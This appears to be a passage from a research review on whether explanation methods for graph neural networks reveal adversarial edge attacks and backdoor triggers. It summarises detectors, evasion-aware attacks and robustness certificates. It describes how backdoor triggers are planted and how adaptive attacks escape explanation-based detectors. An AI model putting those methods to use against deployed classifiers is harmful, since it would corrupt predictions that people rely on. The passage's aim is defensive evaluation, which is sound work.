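The results for FGA-T are better evidence that GNNExplainer responds to an attack. On Cora, GNNExplainer's recall was 17 points higher for FGA-T's edges than for random edges, and its NDCG was nine points higher. FGA-T chooses edges using the gradients of the model that GNNExplainer later explains. Nettack uses a linear surrogate, so some of its edges may matter less to the real model and therefore rank lower.

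The random edges are also a demanding comparison, because they came from the attacker's target class and flipped more than half of the predictions. An accurate explainer should have ranked them highly when they flipped the prediction and low when they failed, since they were then evidence against the model's prediction. A small gap between Nettack and random edges is therefore less damaging than it first appears, but it still means that an edge's rank is a poor guide to whether a skilled attacker chose it.

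Fan and colleagues repeated the test on Citeseer with PGExplainer. The gap in recall between Nettack's edges (40.50%) and random edges (27.37%) was wider, but PGExplainer found fewer of Nettack's edges than GNNExplainer did. They also showed that an attacker who takes the explainer into account can lower its detection rate while still flipping nearly every prediction.

The chance level for altered words would depend on which papers the explainer covers. If an attacker adds three words to a paper that had 20, a random list of 15 of its words would include 65% of the added ones on average. If the explainer scores 600 words across 30 papers, a random list of 15 would include only 2.5%. Recall of 64% would be about chance level in the first case and far above it in the second.

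### Using an explanation to repair the graph

Another way to test an explainer is to undo the changes it points to and see whether the prediction recovers. *GISExplainer* (2024) introduces an explainer that scores groups of edges by how strongly they work together, then tests it this way against Nettack and RL-S2V, an attack that uses reinforcement learning. It is unclear whether the experiment used ten targets from each of the Cora, Citeseer and PubMed networks or ten in total.

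The explainer found the subgraph behind each wrong prediction. That subgraph was assumed to be the altered part of the graph, and a separate rule repaired it based on local smoothness, the tendency of linked nodes to be alike. Accuracy was higher on the repaired graphs than on the attacked ones.

The smoothness rule could have produced much of this improvement, since such rules can remove suspicious edges without using an explanation. Isolating the explainer's contribution would require applying the same rule to a random part of the neighbourhood. The experiment also doesn't count how many of the altered edges were in the subgraph, so it gives no detection rate to compare with Fan and colleagues' figures.

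The result provides little evidence about altered words. The models in the main tests on the citation networks learned only from the graph's structure, according to *GISExplainer*. Changing words would not affect such models. The method is also slow, as explaining five Cora nodes took an average of 3,154 seconds, or about 53 minutes.

### Backdoors with planted subgraphs

In a backdoor attack, the attacker adds a pattern, called a trigger, to some of the training data and usually changes the labels of those examples to a target class. The model learns to associate the trigger with that class. It works normally on data without the trigger, but the attacker can later cause an error by adding the trigger to a new example.

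An explanation might reveal a backdoor more easily than an ordinary attack because a backdoored model depends heavily on one pattern. Jiang and Li (2022), in *Defending Against Backdoor Attack on Graph Nerual Network by Explainability*, tested this on models that classify whole graphs, such as molecules. The triggers were subgraphs, so the experiment concerns changes to structure.

Their defence uses integrated gradients to find the most important edges in a graph, then applies the usual removal and sufficiency tests to them. Fidelity is the fall in the predicted class's probability without those edges, and infidelity is the fall with only those edges. The explainability score is

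fidelity − infidelity.

Suppose a model outputs a probability of 0.95 for a graph that contains a trigger. The probability is 0.10 without the important edges and 0.93 with only those edges. Fidelity is then 0.85, infidelity is 0.02 and the score is 0.83. The evidence in an ordinary graph is usually more spread out, so the three probabilities might be 0.90, 0.60 and 0.70, which gives a score of 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10.

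The defender scores each graph in a small set known to be clean and uses the highest score as the threshold. This limits false alarms if new clean graphs resemble those in the set. With 50 clean graphs, for example, a new clean graph has about a 2% chance of scoring higher than all of them.

When a graph exceeds the threshold, the defence deletes its most important edges. It has to estimate how many to delete, because the defender doesn't know the size of the trigger. Jiang and Li found that a small trigger concentrates importance in a few edges, while a large one spreads it more evenly. They therefore divide the standard deviation of the importance scores by their mean, and the defence deletes fewer edges when this ratio is high.

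In one test on MUTAG, a dataset of chemical compounds, the defence reduced the attack's success rate from 77% to 5%. In a test on AIDS, another set of molecules, accuracy on clean graphs fell by four percentage points. Most of the triggers that the defence missed were in sparse graphs, where removing a few real edges also changes the prediction.

One could apply the same score to words. Suppose the earlier five-word example has only two classes and the explanation is the target's highest-scoring word. Before the attack, the explanation is word 1 and this score is −0.02. After the attack, the explanation is word 3 and the score is 0.15. The attacked paper stands out because one word is enough to support the new prediction and removing it reverses the result. But if the explainer gives word 1 a shared score for all three papers, as GNNExplainer's original mask does, the score before the attack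 is 0.11, and most of the difference disappears.

### Combining several signs of a backdoor

Downer, Wang and Wang (2024), in *Identifying Backdoored Graphs in Graph Neural Network Training*, first checked whether the explanation contains the trigger. Their results were inconsistent. In one MUTAG graph, GNNExplainer's edge mask kept all six edges of the trigger. In a graph from a protein dataset, the explanation mixed the trigger with unaltered parts. In a third example, the explanation kept all the trigger's nodes but left out most of its edges. PGExplainer and CaptumExplainer had similar problems.

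This matters for altered features because even a strong, deliberately planted pattern did not reliably appear in the explanation. Downer and colleagues therefore built a detector that uses seven measurements, six of them from GNNExplainer's output or the way it was calculated:

- the model's confidence when it sees only the explanation
- a version of Jiang and Li's explainability score
- how densely the nodes in the explanation are linked
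- how much node degrees vary within the explanation
- how much node degrees vary in the whole graph
- the step at which GNNExplainer's loss falls fastest
- how much of the total fall in the loss is complete at that step

The fifth measurement needs no explainer. The last two measure how quickly GNNExplainer finds an explanation, on the assumption that a simple, strong trigger is easier to find than ordinary evidence. For each measurement, the defender sets a threshold from clean graphs, usually at the 25th or 75th percentile. The detector flags a graph when enough measurements pass their thresholds. Downer and colleagues recommend requiring two.

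The table shows the average F1 with that setting, along with results for Jiang and Li's score alone and for XGBD, another detector based on explanations. The random attack plants a random subgraph, and the motif attack uses three or four nodes in a pattern meant to look natural. TRAP uses gradients to create a different trigger for each graph, and LIN puts random triggers at unimportant nodes. Downer and colleagues designed the adaptive attack to escape their own detector.

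| Attack | Seven measurements | Explainability score | XGBD | Flagging every graph (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.786 | 0.537 | 0.608 | 0.64 |
| Motif | 0.707 | 0.286 | 0.193 | 0.73 |
| TRAP | 0.790 | 0.617 | 0.450 | 0.72 |
| LIN | 0.797 | 0.569 | 0.741 | 0.65 |
| Adaptive | 0.723 | 0.569 | 0.392 | 0.62 |

The last column is needed because F1 depends on the share of test graphs that are backdoored. If that share is p, flagging every graph gives a recall of 1, a precision of p and an F1 of 2p/(1 + p). The attacks altered 20% of the training graphs, but the share of backdoored graphs in the detection tests seems to have been much higher. When the detector required all seven signs, it found almost no triggers, so its accuracy was probably close to the share of clean graphs. That accuracy was 53% for the random attack, which suggests that about 47% of the test graphs had triggers.

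By this estimate, the detector was clearly better than flagging everything for the random, LIN and adaptive attacks, only slightly better for TRAP, and no better for the motif attack. Jiang and Li's score on its own did worse than flagging everything for all five attacks. Jiang and Li reported much more favourable results, but they measured the drop in the attack's success rate, used a different explainer and chose the threshold differently.

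For the random attack, the reported F1 and accuracy imply that the detector caught about 78% of the backdoored graphs and wrongly flagged about 18% of the clean ones. If only 5% of graphs had triggers, fewer than one in five flagged graphs would contain one.

Downer and colleagues also tested clean-label attacks, which plant triggers without changing any labels, but the results are hard to interpret. With three signs required, they report average accuracy of 0.390 and average F1 of 0.650. A detector that classifies 39% of graphs correctly cannot have an F1 above 0.56, so the two averages may cover different sets of attacks.

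The highest F1 on any dataset was 0.911, for random triggers on MUTAG. But that result required four signs, and a defender wouldn't know in advance that four was the best choice for that dataset.

### Backdoors with triggers in the features

Some backdoors do use node features. For node classification, the attack in *Adaptive Backdoor Attacks with Reasonable Constraints on Graph Neural Networks* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2025) puts its trigger in the features that GNNExplainer ranks highest. The attack in *Clean-Label Graph Backdoor Attack in the Node Classification Task* (Xia, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses GraphLIME's ranking to choose the features for its trigger.

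The trigger uses features that were already important before the attack, so an explainer should rank them highly, but an inspector would see nothing suspicious in their names. To recognise the trigger, the inspector would have to notice that the features' values were unusual, or that the same combination of values appeared in many nodes with the same predicted class.

Dong and colleagues tested two defences, randomised smoothing and Neural Cleanse, which tries to reconstruct a trigger. Neither inspects feature explanations. The detectors by Jiang and Li and by Downer and colleagues were built for whole graphs with planted subgraphs, and several of their measurements depend on edges. We therefore can't infer from their results how well explanations would reveal a trigger made of words.

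### Detectors trained on importance scores

A defender can train a second model to recognise the patterns of importance scores that attacks produce, instead of reading an explanation. Fidel, Bitton and Shabtai did this for images in 2019. They calculated SHAP values, which are estimates of Shapley values, for units inside an image classifier and trained a detector to use them to tell normal images from adversarial ones.

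This approach can use patterns that a person would miss. For example, an attack spread over many features may change the overall distribution of scores without making any single score unusually high. However, a citation network provides less training data than an image collection, and linked papers are not independent examples.

A trained detector also depends on the attacks it was trained on. If all its examples came from Nettack, it might learn to recognize the words Nettack tends to change and miss an attack that tends to change others. Testing it against an attacker who knows how it works is therefore more informative than testing it on more examples of the same attack.

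Downer and colleagues' adaptive attack is a test of this kind for graphs, although their detector uses thresholds instead of a trained model. The detector's average F1 fell from 0.786 against random triggers to 0.723 when the attacker knew how it worked. This reduction is modest, but a different adaptive attack might lower F1 further. The experiment also changed edges again.

### Small changes that alter the explanation

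An attacker may be able to change the explanation without changing the prediction. Li and colleagues studied this for explainers that learn an edge mask, such as GNNExplainer. The attacker adds or removes a few edges so that the explainer picks out different edges.

They imposed four conditions to make the test realistic:

- The edges in the original explanation stay in the graph, since deleting them would change the explanation trivially.
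- The number of changed edges stays within a small budget.
- The graph passes the test on node degrees that Nettack uses, with a much stricter threshold.
- The model's prediction remains correct.

The attacker knows what the explainer optimises and which edges it originally selected, but not the details of how it runs. In one result, changing two edges replaced 70% of the edges in the explanation. The same changes replaced 50% of the edges selected by a different type of explainer.

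In Li and colleagues' example, a model correctly identifies a malicious user on a social network, and the explanation points to the user's links with other malicious users. After an attacker adds links to some ordinary users, the explanation may point to those links instead, and an inspector may suspect the wrong people.

*Explainable Graph Neural Networks Under Fire* (2024) also finds that small changes to a graph can greatly change the explanation without changing the prediction. Its attack, GXAttack, targets PGExplainer, but the altered graphs also disrupted GNNExplainer, SubgraphX and GradCAM, which scores nodes using gradients. Earlier work made larger changes, such as flipping 20% of the edges at random or using a standard attack to alter up to 10%.

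An explanation that differs after an edge change may still be correct, because the model may be relying on different evidence even if it reaches the same answer. Two edges can also be a large change for a target that has only four. Showing that the explainer made a mistake would require testing whether the newly selected edges matter to the prediction, for instance by removing them.

Random variation may also account for some of the difference, since the order of similar weights is partly random under GNNExplainer's default settings. If two runs on the same graph already differ on 30% of the edges, a 70% difference after an attack is less striking than it would be for a deterministic explainer.

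In the linear model with fixed links, changing one word doesn't affect the gradient times input of any other word, whereas an edge edit can change many scores at once. In a nonlinear GCN, a word edit can also change the scores of other words, but no experiment seems to have measured by how much.

### Why explanations can be unstable

Li and colleagues cite earlier work that found the same weakness in image explanations, including a 2019 study by Dombrowski and colleagues. That study gave a geometric reason for the weakness that applies to any model with continuous inputs.

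The inputs to which a model gives the same score form a surface, and the gradient at any point on the surface is perpendicular to it. An attacker can move an input along this surface without changing the score. The gradient points in the same direction everywhere if the surface is flat, as in a linear model, but on a curved surface it turns as the input moves, which changes any explanation based on it.

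A small change to a model's input can greatly change a gradient-based explanation without changing the score, if the surface of inputs with equal scores curves sharply at that point. Suppose a model has two features, x and y, and its score is x² + y². Inputs with equal scores form circles. On a circle of radius 0.1, moving from (0.1, 0) to (0, 0.1) covers a distance of 0.16 along the curve and turns the gradient by 90 degrees, so all the importance shifts from x to y. On a circle of radius 10, moving the same distance turns the gradient by less than one degree.

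The output of a GCN with ReLU is made of flat pieces that meet at a sharp bend wherever a hidden value crosses zero. With 16 hidden units, the prediction for a paper with four neighbours depends on 80 hidden values, so there can be many bends. PubMed's features are real-valued, so an attacker could try to cross some of these bends with tiny feature changes that leave the prediction the same. Cora's features are binary, so they allow far fewer small changes.

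Averaging gradients over a region makes an explanation less sensitive to any one bend in the model's function. Integrated gradients averages them along a path, which should help if the path crosses many flat pieces. But changing the input also moves the path, so the explanation may still change.

### Guarantees for explanations

XGNNCert, a method published in 2025, provides a robustness certificate for explanations as well as predictions. It guarantees that if an attacker alters no more than a certain number of edges, the prediction doesn't change and the new explanation stays close to the original.

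Voting can provide such a guarantee. Suppose a defender divides the graph into 30 parts so that each altered edge can affect only one part. The defender explains each part separately, and an edge gets one vote from each explanation that marks it as important. If one edge has 20 votes and the strongest edge left out of the final explanation has 12, each alteration can take at most one vote from the first and give at most one to the second. After three alterations, the count is at worst 17 to 15, so the first edge still ranks higher, but a fourth could produce a tie.

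Each part of the divided graph contains less evidence than the whole, so it may give a less accurate explanation. The guarantee covers only changes to edges. A similar vote could cover changes to words if the defender divided the vocabulary into groups, but an attacker who can edit many words could affect many votes.

A stable explanation is useful when the prediction is unchanged, but if an attack flips the prediction, the inspector needs the explanation to change too, because the new prediction depends on different evidence. A stability certificate that covers only unchanged predictions therefore doesn't guarantee that an explainer will find the words or edges behind a successful attack.
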